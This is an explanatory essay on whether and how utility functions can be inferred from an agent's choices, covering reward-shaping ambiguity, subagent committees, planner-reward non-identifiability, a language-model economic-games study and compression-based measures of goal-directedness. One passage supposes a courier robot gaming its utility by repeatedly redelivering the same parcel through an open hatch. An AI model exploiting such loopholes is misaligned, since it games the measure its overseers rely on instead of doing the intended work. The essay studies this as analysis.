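Even an observer who knows that the robot is a planner can fit the wrong function. Let r(s, a) be the reward for taking action a in state s, let s′ be the next state, and let β be the weight the agent gives to rewards one step later. Choose any function Φ that assigns a number to each state, and define

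r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + β·E[Φ(s′)] − Φ(s)

An agent that maximises r′ behaves like one that maximises r, because Φ takes away at each step what it added at the step before. According to a theorem in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026), behaviour in a single known environment can at best determine the reward up to the choice of Φ, however much data the observer collects.

For the courier, r could be 1 for handing over a parcel at its address. Let β be 1, and let Φ be 1 when the robot is in the right building with its parcel and 0 otherwise. Then r′ is 1 for going through the correct door and 0 for handing over the parcel. In the old corridors, both rewards produce the same behaviour. After the rerouting, a planner that still maximised r′ would carry library parcels through the red door to the laboratory, like the robot with the table.

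Watching the robot both before and after the rerouting would rule out r′. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which compares economists' and computer scientists' methods for inferring preferences, cites a related 2022 proof. An inferred reward is guaranteed to transfer to new environments, even if it remains partly undetermined, when the known environments differ enough in where actions lead (technically, when their matrices of transition probabilities are linearly independent).

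### Influences that bid

An agent made of shards, the learned influences that shard theory describes, may have no overall plan. Suppose two influences guide the courier. The delivery influence is always active and bids 1 for each parcel the courier could deliver. The charge influence is active only when a charger is in view, and bids 3 against any long trip. The library is far and has two parcels due, while the laboratory is close and has one.

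| Option | Total bid, no charger in view | Total bid, charger in view |
|---|---|---|
| Library | 2 | 2 − 3 = −1 |
| Laboratory | 1 | 1 |
| Charger | not available | 0 |

The robot prefers the library to the laboratory, the laboratory to the charger, and the charger to the library. No fixed utility function over the three destinations fits this cycle. When all three are available, the robot goes to the laboratory, so adding the charger switches its choice from the library to the laboratory. Random utility models can't explain this switch either, because in those models adding an option never makes an existing one more likely to be chosen.

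The cycle arises because the presence of one option triggers an influence that also affects the bids for the others. If the two influences were always active, there would be no cycle, because their bids would add up to the fixed utility function in the right-hand column of the table. A contextual utility function can easily describe the cycle, since the observer can see whether a charger is in view.

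After the corridors were rerouted, such a robot would behave like the table if its influences bid for the red door, but like the planner if they bid for reaching the library and it used a map.

### A committee whose members can veto

*Why Subagents?*, by the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth, describes an agent that keeps whichever pizza it has, pepperoni or mushroom, when offered the other. A committee could behave this way if one member wanted pepperoni, another wanted mushroom and every change needed both votes. Wentworth distinguishes this from indifference, because an indifferent agent would accept a free swap in either direction.

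A utility function can still describe this case if we give the two pizzas the same utility and add a rule that the agent keeps what it has when there is a tie. *Why Not Subagents?*, a later post by Wentworth and David Lorell, gives an example where this doesn't work. In it, John and David share a pizza and swap it for another only if both prefer the new one.

| Pizza | Value to John | Value to David |
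|---|---|---|
| Sausage | 4 | 4 |
| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 |
| Mushroom | 2 | 1 |
| Anchovy | 1 | 3 |
| Cheese | 0 | 0 |

The pair will not trade between mushroom and anchovy in either direction, so a utility function would have to give those two pizzas the same number. The same is true of anchovy and pepperoni. Mushroom and pepperoni would then have the same number too, but the pair will gladly trade mushroom for pepperoni. So no utility function over pizzas fits the pair's choices, even with the rule about ties.

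The order of offers also matters. If John and David start with cheese and someone offers anchovy and then pepperoni, they end up with anchovy, because David vetoes the second swap. If the offers come in the opposite order, they get pepperoni, because John vetoes the anchovy. An observer who saw only the final pizza would see the committee choose differently from the same offers.

A utility function that also depends on the pizza they now hold can describe the committee. If h is the present pizza and x is the one on offer, define

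U(x, h) = the smaller of u_John(x) − u_John(h) and u_David(x) − u_David(h)

The committee accepts x whenever U(x, h) is above zero. It swaps mushroom for pepperoni because the two differences are both 1, but it doesn't swap anchovy for pepperoni, where they are 2 and −1. This is a contextual utility function, but it still has content, because two fixed lists of five numbers determine its prediction for every possible offer.

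Wentworth argues that a committee of this kind can represent any preferences over finitely many options, as long as they contain no cycles. Each member has a scale, and the committee prefers B to A exactly when B is higher on every scale. The order dimension of the preferences is the smallest number of scales needed to represent them. It is two for the pizzas, and it can be infinite if there are infinitely many options.

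The construction extends to agents whose preferences depend on how they reached their current state. Wentworth imagines an agent that prefers New York to Boston after coming from Washington, but Boston to New York after coming from Philadelphia. We can split "New York" into two states, one for each origin, so that the preferences depend only on the current state. The agent can't move directly between the two versions of New York, so it has no preference between them, and a committee can represent this missing preference. Similarly, a financial market has a hidden state, the distribution of wealth among its traders. Two markets with the same prices may hold different portfolios because different traders got rich earlier.

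One commenter asked whether this showed anything about minds, since people who say that a mind has several parts usually mean more than that its preferences are incomplete. Wentworth replied that the absence of cycles is a demanding condition, but agreed that an agent can behave like a committee without being one. He conjectured that evolution rarely produces such agents, because most small changes to a design that isn't a committee would introduce wasteful cycles. The condition is easier to meet when we divide states more finely, and an agent whose state includes its whole history always meets it because it can never return to an earlier state.

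*Why Not Subagents?* withdraws part of the earlier argument. Wentworth had held that incomplete preferences needn't leave an agent worse off, but John and David can both do better by signing a contract. John gives up his veto on swaps from mushroom to anchovy, and David gives up his on swaps from anchovy to pepperoni. The committee now ranks the pizzas sausage, pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom, cheese, so one utility function describes it.

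Whether both gain from the contract depends on which offers they get. Suppose that on 20 evenings they have mushroom and someone offers anchovy, and on 60 evenings they have anchovy and someone offers pepperoni. The simple contract would then hurt David, who would give up anchovy three times as often as he gained it. They can fix this by drawing lots when they sign, so that David gives up his veto with probability only one third.

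| Average number of evenings with | Mushroom | Anchovy | Pepperoni | David's total utility | John's total utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No contract | 20 | 60 | 0 | 200 | 100 |
| Both give up their vetoes | 0 | 20 | 60 | 180 | 200 |
| John gives his up, David does with probability 1/3 | 0 | 60 | 20 | 220 | 120 |

On average, the lottery replaces 20 mushroom pizzas with 20 pepperoni ones and leaves the number of anchovy pizzas unchanged, so both men gain. A utility function then describes the committee whatever the result of the draw. If David keeps his veto, anchovy and pepperoni rank equally, above mushroom, and the committee keeps whichever of the two it has.

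Wentworth and Lorell argue that such a contract is available whenever an agent prefers B to A but has no preference between either of them and some third option C. If no such options exist, a utility function with ties already describes the agent. They present this as a sketch, not a rigorous proof. It assumes that the members expect the same offers, can agree on how to divide the gains, and look ahead when they sign even though they consider only the present swap when they trade. An observer needs to know whether the members can make binding agreements, because if they can't, their choices will go on depending on where they started. Whether real agents come under pressure to remove such gaps in their preferences is a separate question.

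### One policy, many goals

Inferring what an agent values is harder than predicting what it will do. The agent may pursue its goals badly, so an observer has to infer both the goals and the way the agent pursues them. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017), Armstrong and Mindermann proved how little an observer can learn about these from behaviour. They use "planner" for any function p that turns a reward function R into a policy. The planner includes all the agent's biases and mistakes. A pair (p, R) is compatible with a policy π if p(R) = π.

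The observer in their theorem already knows the whole policy, including what the robot would do after every possible rerouting, so more experiments can't help her. These are some of the pairs compatible with the policy of a courier that usually delivers its parcels.

| Pair | What it implies about the courier |
|---|---|
| (p, R) | It values deliveries and is fairly good at making them. |
| (−p, −R) | It dislikes deliveries and is bad at avoiding them. |
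| (p_π, 0) | It values nothing, and its planner ignores reward and always outputs π. |
| (p_g, R_π) | It takes the action with the highest immediate reward, which is 1 for whatever π does and 0 for anything else. |

The second pair negates both the planner and the reward function. The planner −p does with any reward function what p would do with that function's negative, so (−p)(−R) = p(R) = π. The third pair is the stored table again, now with an entry for every situation. The fourth uses nearly the same function that Shah used to show that every policy maximises some utility function.

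All four pairs predict the same choices, so the ambiguity doesn't matter to someone who only wants to predict the robot as it is. It does matter to an engineer who wants to improve the robot's planning, because a better planner will deliver more parcels if the first pair is right and fewer if the second is. It also matters to an assistant that tries to give the robot what it values. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem to show that caution can't guarantee such an assistant low regret, where regret is how far it falls short of the best possible result. Whatever the assistant does, there is some reward function for which its regret is at least half the largest regret possible.

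Choosing the simplest pair, as scientists often do with theories, does little to identify the intended one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a pair's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Adding the short instruction "apply p to R" to any program for a compatible pair gives a program for π. A few more symbols turn that into a program for the pair that ignores reward, or for the pair with Shah's function, so the shortest programs for those two pairs are at most slightly longer than the one for the simplest compatible pair. Reversing both signs also takes only a few symbols, so the shortest programs for the intended pair and its double negation have almost the same length.

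This doesn't prove that the intended pair is longer than the others, which Armstrong and Mindermann only conjecture. They argue mainly that the intended pair must contain a lot of information about which choices are mistakes. In one experiment, for instance, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, apparently more for chocolate than for wine. A reasonable account of those people's goals would have to specify the size of each error. People also disagree about what counts as an error. In a study of the Allais choices, participants differed on which pattern was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing arguments.

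A critic has replied that if goals and planning do produce a person's behaviour, the shortest program for π might itself contain the intended p and R. The intended pair would then be as simple as any other. This is possible. Nobody has found a simple way to extract people's mistakes from their behaviour, but that is only weak evidence against this possibility. Even then, the double negation would be just a few symbols longer than the intended pair, and a change of programming language could reverse so small a difference.

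We can select the intended pair only by assuming something about the agent that we can't infer from its behaviour, which Armstrong and Mindermann call a normative assumption. If we assume that the robot takes actions it values highly more often than actions it values less, we exclude the double negation and the planner that ignores reward. We can exclude Shah's function by assuming that the robot values parcels and charge rather than its own movements. Researchers often assume "noisy rationality", in which the probability of an action rises exponentially with its value. This assumption works well when errors are random, but if a person makes the same mistake repeatedly, we will interpret the mistake as a preference.

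Looking inside the agent can also help identify what it wants. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice holding a very strong hand in a poker game against Bob. Bob has been betting confidently, and Alice calls. She may want his money and think, based on her cards, that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing and think, based on his confidence, that he has the better hand. Reading Alice's algorithm could help distinguish these motives by showing whether it estimates her chances of winning from the cards and calls when they are above a half, or estimates them from Bob's behaviour and calls when they are below a half. This helps only if the parts of the algorithm mean what they seem to mean, which is hard to establish for a brain or a neural network.

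### Fitting goals and mistakes together

Researchers who study real agents must choose some assumptions and test how well the result predicts the agents' decisions. In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) did this with Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B. Each language model played three games with a scripted partner, and the prompt stated the partner's rule. Games lasted one to five rounds, and in each round the model received 10 tokens and chose a number from 0 to 10.

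In the public goods game, that number was a contribution that benefited the partner but cost the model part of what it gave. In the collective-risk dilemma, both players might lose money if their contributions fell short of a threshold. In the common-pool game, the number was the effort put into exploiting a shared resource, which could collapse. Choices also affected an environmental score that was separate from the money. The utility function was

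U = (1/10) · {θ_m·[(1 − θ_a)·X + θ_a·Y] − θ_eq·|X − Y| + θ_env·E}

where X is the model's money, Y is the partner's and E is the environmental score. The weights θ_m, θ_eq and θ_env cover money, equality and the environment, and their sizes add up to 1. The number θ_a is the share of the money weight that goes to the partner.

Five further numbers describe how the model falls short of maximising U.

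| Number | What it measures |
|---|---|
| δ | How much later rounds count compared with the present one |
| ω | How often the model considers only the present round |
| β | How reliably it picks actions with higher value |
| b | How strongly it tends to repeat its previous action |
| ε | How often it picks at random |

The probability of an action a is then

P(a) = (1 − ε)·[(1 − ω)·p_full(a) + ω·p_one(a)] + ε/11

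where p_full comes from planning to the end of the game and p_one from considering only the present round. Both include β and b, and there are 11 possible actions.

Choices in a repeated public goods game can separate a model's goals from how far ahead it plans. Suppose each token contributed to the public good returns 0.6 to the contributor and 0.8 to the partner, and the partner copies the model's contribution from the previous round. Contributing a token then costs the model 0.4 now and earns it 0.8 in the next round. A model that cares only about its own money will contribute in every round except the last if it plans ahead, and in no round if it doesn't. A model that divides its concern for money between the two players, with more than a third going to the partner's money, will contribute in the last round as well. A fitted utility function with no parameter for how far ahead the model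 plans would have to attribute all these differences to what the model values.

Abels and colleagues ran 500 scenarios of each game and varied the priorities in the prompt using 24 descriptions, such as one of somebody who cares only about the environment. They fitted the nine numbers to three quarters of the scenarios and predicted choices in the rest. Fitting the priorities and fitting the mistakes each improved the predictions. The full model generally predicted better than a perfect planner with the priorities described in the prompt. It also did better than a version that kept those priorities and fitted only the mistakes. This improvement was statistically significant in all three games on all six measures, which included how often the model's top prediction was right and how much probability it gave to the actual choice. The full model also did better than a perfect planner with fitted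 priorities on most measures.

The fitted priorities broadly followed the prompts, with correlations of 0.92 in the collective-risk dilemma, 0.89 in the public goods game and 0.87 in the common-pool game, but they differed between games for the same prompt. When the prompt described somebody who cares only about the environment, the average environmental weight was 0.99 in the collective-risk dilemma, 0.88 in the public goods game and 0.42 in the common-pool game. The language models' priorities may depend on the game. The model of their mistakes may also fit one game worse than another, so that errors in describing how they decide show up as differences in what they value.

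The gap between games and questionnaires was larger. Abels and colleagues also gave the language models 15 tests made up of one-off choices, such as dividing money with a stranger. Ten were established tests and five were new. When the prompt included no priorities, all three models weighted their own money and the other person's about equally in these tests, but put almost all the weight on their own money in the games. Short planning can't be the whole explanation, because the gap remained in the final round, when there was nothing left to plan for.

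Abels and colleagues took all the numbers fitted in one game and used them unchanged to predict choices in another. They compared these predictions with those of a perfect planner that had the priorities described in the prompt. The transferred model predicted the actual choice more often than the planner in most cases, including every transfer to the collective-risk dilemma. It did slightly worse for Qwen in the common-pool game, and for Muse in the transfer from the common-pool game to the public goods game. For all three language models, the numbers fitted in the collective-risk dilemma transferred best. Predictions of overall payoffs were more mixed, and were worse than the planner's in every transfer from the common-pool game to the public goods game.

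The transferred model also gave the actual choices more probability than the perfect planner did in every case, but this is weak evidence, because the perfect planner puts nearly all its probability on one action and so scores very badly whenever it is wrong. A harder test would have compared the transferred model with one that had no goals and carried over only habits, such as how often the language model picked each number. The transferred model carried goals and mistakes over to the new game together, so its success doesn't show that the goals would have transferred alone.

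The fit handles the planner–reward ambiguity through assumptions. The number β can't be negative, which rules out a planner that systematically picks the worst action. The starting probabilities also favour agents that plan to the end and make few random choices. These assumptions are sensible, but they weren't established by the choices, and Abels and colleagues accept that joint fitting doesn't prove there is only one way to divide goals from mistakes. They also note that a language model needn't compute anything like these formulas for its choices to fit them.

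### A yardstick or a target

Alex Turner, who helped develop shard theory, accepts that utility functions may describe such agents but doubts that the agents treat them as goals. He thinks a utility function is more like a yardstick by which the agent's influences settle tradeoffs in particular contexts than a goal the agent pursues everywhere.

Turner's example is an agent whose decisions are shaped by two influences, one favoring dogs and the other diamonds. If thoughts of dogs keep interrupting its work, it may end up with fewer of both. A consistent way of trading dogs off against diamonds would serve both influences better. But because those influences also shape which utility function it adopts, the agent wouldn't knowingly choose one whose maximum seemed absurd to it, such as a universe filled with the smallest things that count as dogs and diamonds. Nor would it spend much effort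 working out trade-offs for situations it never expects to face.

The courier shows how the two readings differ. At the depot it accepts any parcel that costs less than 6 points of charge, which fits U = 6 × (parcels delivered) + (charge left). Suppose somebody leaves the library's returns hatch open, so the robot can take out a parcel it has delivered and deliver it again for 2 points of charge. Each repetition adds 4 to U. If U is the robot's target and it plans well, it will look for tricks like this and repeat them until its battery runs low. If U only ranks its options at the depot, the robot may never consider the hatch. Even if it does, an influence that developed from bringing new parcels to people might not favor the trick.

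The as-if defence works well for choices at the depot, where both robots behave identically and an exchange rate of 6 is enough to predict what they do. But we can't use it to predict what will happen at the hatch. Economists have met the same difficulty. Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that patterns in people's past behaviour can be a poor guide to the effects of a new government policy, because people may change how they decide when the policy changes. Many economists responded by trying to estimate the preferences and constraints behind the patterns. This approach requires a model that stays accurate when the rules change, though the model still doesn't have to be a realistic account of what happens in people's heads.

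We can test Turner's view only if we specify in advance which contexts the yardstick covers. For the courier, the observer could estimate the exchange rate at the depot, then list some new situations that resemble the robot's training and some that don't. On Turner's view, the rate will hold in the first group and may fail in the second, whereas a robot with U as its target should apply the same rate in both.

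## When is a utility function a faithful and compact summary of an agent's tradeoffs?

An exchange rate of 6 points of charge per parcel can replace hundreds of entries in the observer's notebook on the courier robot. She can judge this summary by how much shorter it is than the notebook, after adding a list of the choices it gets wrong, and by how well it predicts choices that aren't in the notebook. The difference in length is easier to calculate than the accuracy of the predictions.

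### A code in two parts

Suppose the observer wants to send her whole record of the agent's choices to a colleague who already knows which options the agent faced. With a two-part code, she first sends a rule for predicting the choices, consisting of a utility function and the instruction to take whichever option has the higher utility. Then she lists the choices that don't fit the rule. Both parts count towards the message's length in bits, so a simple rule with many exceptions can make a longer message than a more complicated rule with few. Picking out one of N equally likely possibilities takes log₂ N bits. The figures below exclude the instruction to maximise because it is the same for every utility function.

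An agent that chooses between every two of 10 outcomes makes 45 choices, which take 45 bits to record one by one. If the choices contain no cycles, they all follow from a ranking of the outcomes. There are 10! = 3,628,800 rankings, and log₂ 10! is about 21.8, so a ranking takes less than half as many bits. The difference grows with the number of outcomes. For 100 outcomes, there are 4,950 pairs, but a ranking takes only about 525 bits.

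If the ranking gets k choices wrong, the observer has to send the number k, which could be anything from 0 to 45, and then identify the k pairs. This takes

E(k) = log₂ 46 + log₂ C(45, k)

bits, where C(45, k) is the number of ways to pick k pairs out of 45. One exception costs 5.5 + 5.5 = 11.0 bits, and five cost 5.5 + 20.2 = 25.7 bits. With four exceptions, the ranking and its list take 44.5 bits, barely less than the raw record. With five they take 47.5. A ranking can therefore predict 40 of the 45 choices correctly and still save nothing.

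Now suppose the agent faces the same 45 choices in each of five contexts, such as five kinds of weather. The raw record takes 5 × 45 = 225 bits. If the choices within each context form a ranking, a contextual utility function describes them with five rankings and no exceptions, which takes 5 × 21.8, or about 109 bits. A fixed utility function uses one shared ranking plus a list of exceptions for each context, which takes 21.8 + 5·E(k) bits.

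| Exceptions in each context | One list of exceptions | Shared ranking and five lists | Five separate rankings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.5 | 49.4 | 109.0 |
| 1 | 11.0 | 76.9 | 109.0 |
| 2 | 15.5 | 99.2 | 109.0 |
| 3 | 19.3 | 118.4 | 109.0 |
| 5 | 25.7 | 150.5 | 109.0 |

The fixed function gives the shorter description when there are at most two exceptions per context, and the contextual function does when there are three or more. With five exceptions, the fixed function is still much shorter than the raw record, so an observer who compared it only with that record would think it a good summary and miss the better, contextual one.

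The fixed function can become the shorter description as the number of contexts grows, because its ranking is stated only once. With three exceptions per context, it is shorter when there are at least nine contexts, but with four it is never shorter, because each list of exceptions takes 22.7 bits, more than a whole new ranking.

These results depend on how the exceptions are encoded. The lists above allow any five pairs to be exceptions, but reversing five arbitrary choices in a ranking usually creates a cycle. Of the 1,221,759 possible sets of five, only 1,068 produce another ranking when reversed. If the observer knows that the choices in every context form a ranking, she can use a code that covers only those sets. The description with five exceptions per context then takes about 100 bits in total, fewer than the five separate rankings. It is still a contextual utility function, built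 from a common ranking with changes in each context.

Adding a context takes far fewer bits if it changes only one number. Suppose the courier sees 100 parcels in the warm week and 100 in the cold week, with listed costs spread evenly from 0 to 10 points, and its limit is 6 points in the warm week and 3 in the cold. If the observer picks each limit from 16 possible values, each limit takes 4 bits. Any single limit between 3 and 6 gets 30 of the 200 choices wrong, and listing those exceptions brings the description to about 130 bits. Using a separate limit for each week takes 8 bits and gets every choice right.

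### Functions as long as the record

Shah's all-purpose utility function gives 1 to whatever the agent's policy does and 0 to everything else. It never needs a list of exceptions, so the first part of the code accounts for the full length. For the 45 pairs, the observer has to state which option scores 1 in each pair, which takes 45 bits, as many as the raw record. The function is short if the policy is simple, like "always twitch". But anyone can read the policy off the function, so the function can't be appreciably shorter than a direct description of the policy.

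Giving the function a short name doesn't help either. In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) considers describing six pictures, each made of 900 black or white dots, by calling them A to F. A letter seems much shorter than a list of dots, but it works only for a receiver who already has the six pictures. A system with a name for every possible picture would need names up to 900 bits long.

### Compressing the world instead of the agent

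*Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization* (2021), a post by John Wentworth, also connects utility with compression, but what gets shorter there is a description of the world the agent acts on. Take a utility function u over a finite set of states and turn it into a probability distribution:

P(x) = 2^u(x) / Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The most efficient code for this distribution uses −log₂ P(x) = log₂ Z − u(x) bits for state x. Each extra unit of utility makes the state's description one bit shorter. An agent that maximises expected utility therefore minimises the expected length of the description of whatever state it brings about.

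Suppose the courier robot's shift can end with two parcels delivered (utility 2), one delivered (1), the robot lost (0) or its battery dead (0). The values of 2^u are 4, 2, 1 and 1, so the probabilities are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, and the code lengths are 1, 2, 3 and 3 bits. Reporting how the shift ended therefore takes fewer bits on average when the robot does its job better.

The theorem holds for every utility function on a finite set of states, including functions too long for anyone to write down. One commenter imagined a world with 2¹⁰⁰ states and an agent that dislikes a random 2⁹⁸ of them. The agent fits the theorem if it always reaches a state it likes. But the disliked states follow no pattern, so stating its utility function would take about 0.8 × 2¹⁰⁰ bits, which would make the function useless as a summary of the agent.

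The commenter objected that the title overstates the result, because avoiding a quarter of the states reduces the description only from 100 bits to 99.58. That figure comes from counting the remaining states equally. Wentworth's code can give disliked states much longer descriptions, because multiplying u by a positive constant changes the code lengths without changing the agent's preferences. For the same reason, the number of bits saved doesn't measure how much the agent cares.

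### What a summary should predict

A short rule that fits a long record will usually fit further choices of the same kind. Suppose the observer names 16 possible exchange rates in advance, and one of them fits 200 choices drawn at random. A rate that is wrong about at least 5 per cent of such choices fits all 200 with probability at most 0.95²⁰⁰. The chance that any of the 16 rates is that bad and still fits is at most 16 × 0.95²⁰⁰, or about 1 in 1,800. This guarantee weakens as she allows more functions, and it disappears once she allows enough to fit any record.

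The calculation assumes that new choices come from the same source as the old ones. Suppose that in the first month every parcel listed above 6 points also weighs more than 4 kilograms, and every other parcel weighs less. The rules "refuse anything above 6 points" and "refuse anything above 4 kilograms" are about equally short, and both fit the whole month. Then a parcel arrives that weighs 1 kilogram but is listed at 9 points because its address is far away. If the robot takes it, the robot was responding to weight all along, even though the exchange rate was a short and accurate summary of the first month.

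A faithful summary therefore has to pass several kinds of test.

| What the utility function should get right | A test for the courier |
|---|---|
| Choices left out of the fit | Estimate the rate from half the parcels and predict the rest |
| Exchange rates measured in different ways | Compare parcels with charge directly, then by way of a third good |
| Choices in new contexts | Predict what the robot will accept on another campus |
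| Choices after actions change their consequences | Reroute the corridors and predict which door it will take |

The third good could be time. If the robot gives up either 6 points of charge or 3 minutes for a parcel, and 2 points to save a minute, the rates agree, because 3 minutes at 2 points each make 6 points. If it gives up 4 points to save a minute, the indirect rate is 12 points per parcel but the direct rate is still 6, so no utility function with constant rates fits. A curved utility function, such as one that uses the logarithm of charge, allows exchange rates to vary, but only in the way the function implies.

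A fixed function can predict choices in new contexts better than a contextual one, even when the contextual one gives the shorter description of the record. Five separate rankings for five kinds of weather give no prediction for a sixth, but a shared ranking makes a prediction for all 45 choices. It will get about 40 of them right if the sixth kind, like the others, has about five exceptions. To make predictions for new contexts, the contextual function needs a rule that connects the contexts, such as a limit that falls with temperature.

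When the consequences of an agent's actions change, its choices can be hard to predict even for an observer who has the right utility function. In an example from *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, an AI system chooses between two treatments and tries to make as many patients healthy as possible. Patients come in five equally common types, two of which naturally share a certain blood pressure. A second drug then gives everybody that blood pressure. The observer knows the system's goal and all the effects each treatment had before the drug arrived, but two models of the disease fit that evidence perfectly.

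| Share of patients who become healthy | Treatment 0 | Treatment 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Before the second drug, in both models | 2/5 | 3/5 |
| With the second drug, in model A | 1/5 | 4/5 |
| With the second drug, in model B | 4/5 | 2/5 |

The models disagree about how the other three types of patient would respond at a blood pressure they had never had. The system will choose treatment 1 if it has learned model A and treatment 0 if it has learned model B. Evidence from several environments can narrow the possibilities. But if the system learns only that something about blood pressure has changed, its past behaviour can't rule out either treatment. So a wrong prediction after such a change may come from a wrong guess about the system's beliefs, even if the utility function is right.

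### Real patterns

We take what Dennett calls the "intentional stance" when we predict something's behavior by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. This lets us easily predict that a person will duck when somebody throws a brick at them, which we could never work out by tracing light from the brick to the eye and signals through the nerves. In *Real Patterns*, Dennett defends such predictions with an argument about compression. The pictures in his example show five black bars, which he made by printing ten black dots, then ten white, and so on, with random errors. We can describe such a picture with a two-part code: "ten black, ten white, with the following exceptions".

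If a quarter of the 900 dots are wrong, the exceptions take about 735 bits by the same formula as before, and the rule adds only a few more. If half the dots are wrong, the exceptions take about 905 bits, which is more than a dot-by-dot copy. Dennett counts a pattern as real if some description of the data is shorter than the copy, whether or not anybody has found it. The philosopher James McAllister identifies Dennett's other criterion as projectability, which means that a pattern carries over to new cases.

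The shortest description isn't always the most useful. Dennett imagines that Jones uses a simple pattern and tolerates many errors, while Brown works harder to use a complicated pattern with fewer errors. Both can make money by betting on their predictions. Which pattern is better depends on how quickly they need an answer and how serious a mistake would be. A two-part code ignores how serious mistakes are, because it uses as many bits to correct a wrong prediction about a cheap parcel as one about driving into traffic.

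Two short descriptions of the same person could also be equally reliable for years and then give opposite predictions about a life-or-death decision. Dennett thinks there may be no deeper fact about which description is correct, since defenders of each can treat its failures as noise. With a robot, the observer can look for situations where two summaries disagree and test those first. This often settles which is better, as with the light parcel for a distant address. But on Dennett's view, each summary might predict some of the disputed cases correctly, with no pattern that would help anyone improve either one.

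### Agents and devices in bits

Orseau and colleagues' comparison of agents with devices quantifies these ideas. An object moves up, down, left or right through a grid that contains four coloured balloons. The device description is a lookup table that gives the next move for each combination of the last move and what is directly in front of the object. The agent description is that the object wants to reach one of the balloons and sometimes makes mistakes. The probability each description assigns to the path gives a code length. Averaging over all possible lookup tables or goals adds length for the choice of one, much like the first part of a two-part code. The results table shows their results converted to bits. A plain copy of the path takes 2 bits per step because there are four directions.

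| Path | Device | Agent with one goal | Plain copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running in circles for 25 steps | 26 | 54 | 50 |
| Reaching a balloon in 66 steps, when 36 were enough | 121 | 104 | 132 |
| Moving at random for 100 steps | 204 | 208 | 200 |

For the circles, attributing a goal is worse than having no theory. The roundabout route to the balloon took almost twice as long as necessary, but it is still shorter to describe as an agent's path. Neither description compresses the random path.

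On another path, the object heads for one balloon, turns back before reaching it and goes to a different one. Describing this path takes 133 bits if the object is treated as an agent with one fixed goal, 93 if it is treated as a device, and 44 if it is treated as an agent that can switch goals. The third description sets the probability of a switch at step t to 1/(t + 1), so allowing for switches that never happen adds at most log₂(t + 1) bits, which is under 7 bits after 100 steps. A dynamic utility function therefore gives the shortest description of this path, provided that changes of goal are rare. The researchers steered the object themselves, so the example shows how to make the comparison but not how often real agents switch goals.

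The contest also favoured agents in one respect, because the agent description included a map and a planner that didn't count towards its length, while the devices could react only to the square in front. If a device could be any computer program, one of the devices would itself be a planner, so calling something an agent could never shorten its description by more than the length of that planner's program. The saving could still be large for a short record, and the system doesn't have to plan for there to be one. The part of the Go program AlphaGo that picks moves directly, without searching ahead, is a reactive device, but "it wants to win" is a much shorter description of it than a list of its weights.

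### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, measure how much better a utility function predicts an agent's actions than random guessing does. They compare the agent with a family of imperfect maximisers. For a single decision, these are logit models in which every utility is multiplied by a number β, the maximiser's reliability, and P_β(a) is the resulting probability of action a. For each level of expected utility, the family contains the most random policy that achieves it, so it assumes nothing about the agent beyond how well it does. The score, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), is

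MEG = the highest average, over all values of β, of log P_β(a) − log(1/n)

where n is the number of available actions and the average is over the actions the agent takes.

Suppose a mouse can go left or right, and there is cheese on one side. If it always goes towards the cheese, MEG is log 2, which is 1 bit (0.69 nats). If it does so 80 per cent of the time, MEG is 0.28 bits (0.19 nats). The observer saves that many bits per choice, on average, by assuming that the mouse wants the cheese. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 1 bit, because β can be negative.

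MEG counts only the length saved in the second part of a two-part code and ignores the length of the first part, which describes the utility function. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that every deterministic policy therefore gets the maximum score for some utility function over its own actions, as in Shah's construction. They avoid this by measuring goal-directedness towards other variables, such as whether the mouse gets the cheese, and mention a penalty for complicated functions as an alternative. The score then depends on which variables the observer picks, and an agent may look aimless if she leaves out the one it cares about.

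One of their experiments shows how a utility function can fit an agent's behavior too closely. They computed the best policy for reaching a target region on a small grid, then enlarged the region in steps. The score for the true reward fell, because reaching an easier target is weaker evidence that the agent was aiming for it. The score for the best-fitting utility function stayed high. The agent always went to the nearest part of the target, so a function that rewarded only those squares predicted its path better than the true reward did. But if something blocked those squares, a planner with the true reward would head for the rest of the target, and the better-fitting function would not predict that.

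A theorem in the same paper points to a similar problem. If an agent can affect a later outcome only through some intermediate state, it scores at least as high for the intermediate state as for the outcome. An agent working towards a result next week therefore scores at least as high for tomorrow's state of the world as for that result. This makes long-term goals easier to detect, but a high score for tomorrow's state can't show that the agent values that state for its own sake.

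MEG also measures prediction only in the situations the agent reaches. Two policies that differ in a single early move may get very different scores because that move leads them to different situations. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that experiments which change the environment might distinguish an agent's true goals from those that merely happen to fit its behavior, but they leave this to later work.

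### Disputes over measuring goals

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. In one of their examples, a mouse ends up in the same black hole whichever way it moves, so random wandering looks the same as perfect pursuit of the hole. This isn't a serious problem for MEG, because if every action has the same utility, P_β is the same as random guessing for every β, and the score is 0.

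Their point about how finely to describe a goal is stronger. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want that piece, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. Offering it cream cheese would rule out some of these goals, but an observer can always describe the remaining ones more finely. Other agents make the problem harder. If one mouse sees another move away from the cheese, it has to work out whether the other is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. Each mouse's best move then depends on what it thinks the other will do, and the calculations soon become too complex to manage.

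Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a score shows only how well a formal model fits a system. The same is true of code lengths. Still, observers who agree on the options, the domain and the code will calculate the same length, and who wrote a summary doesn't affect whether it predicts the robot's next choice.

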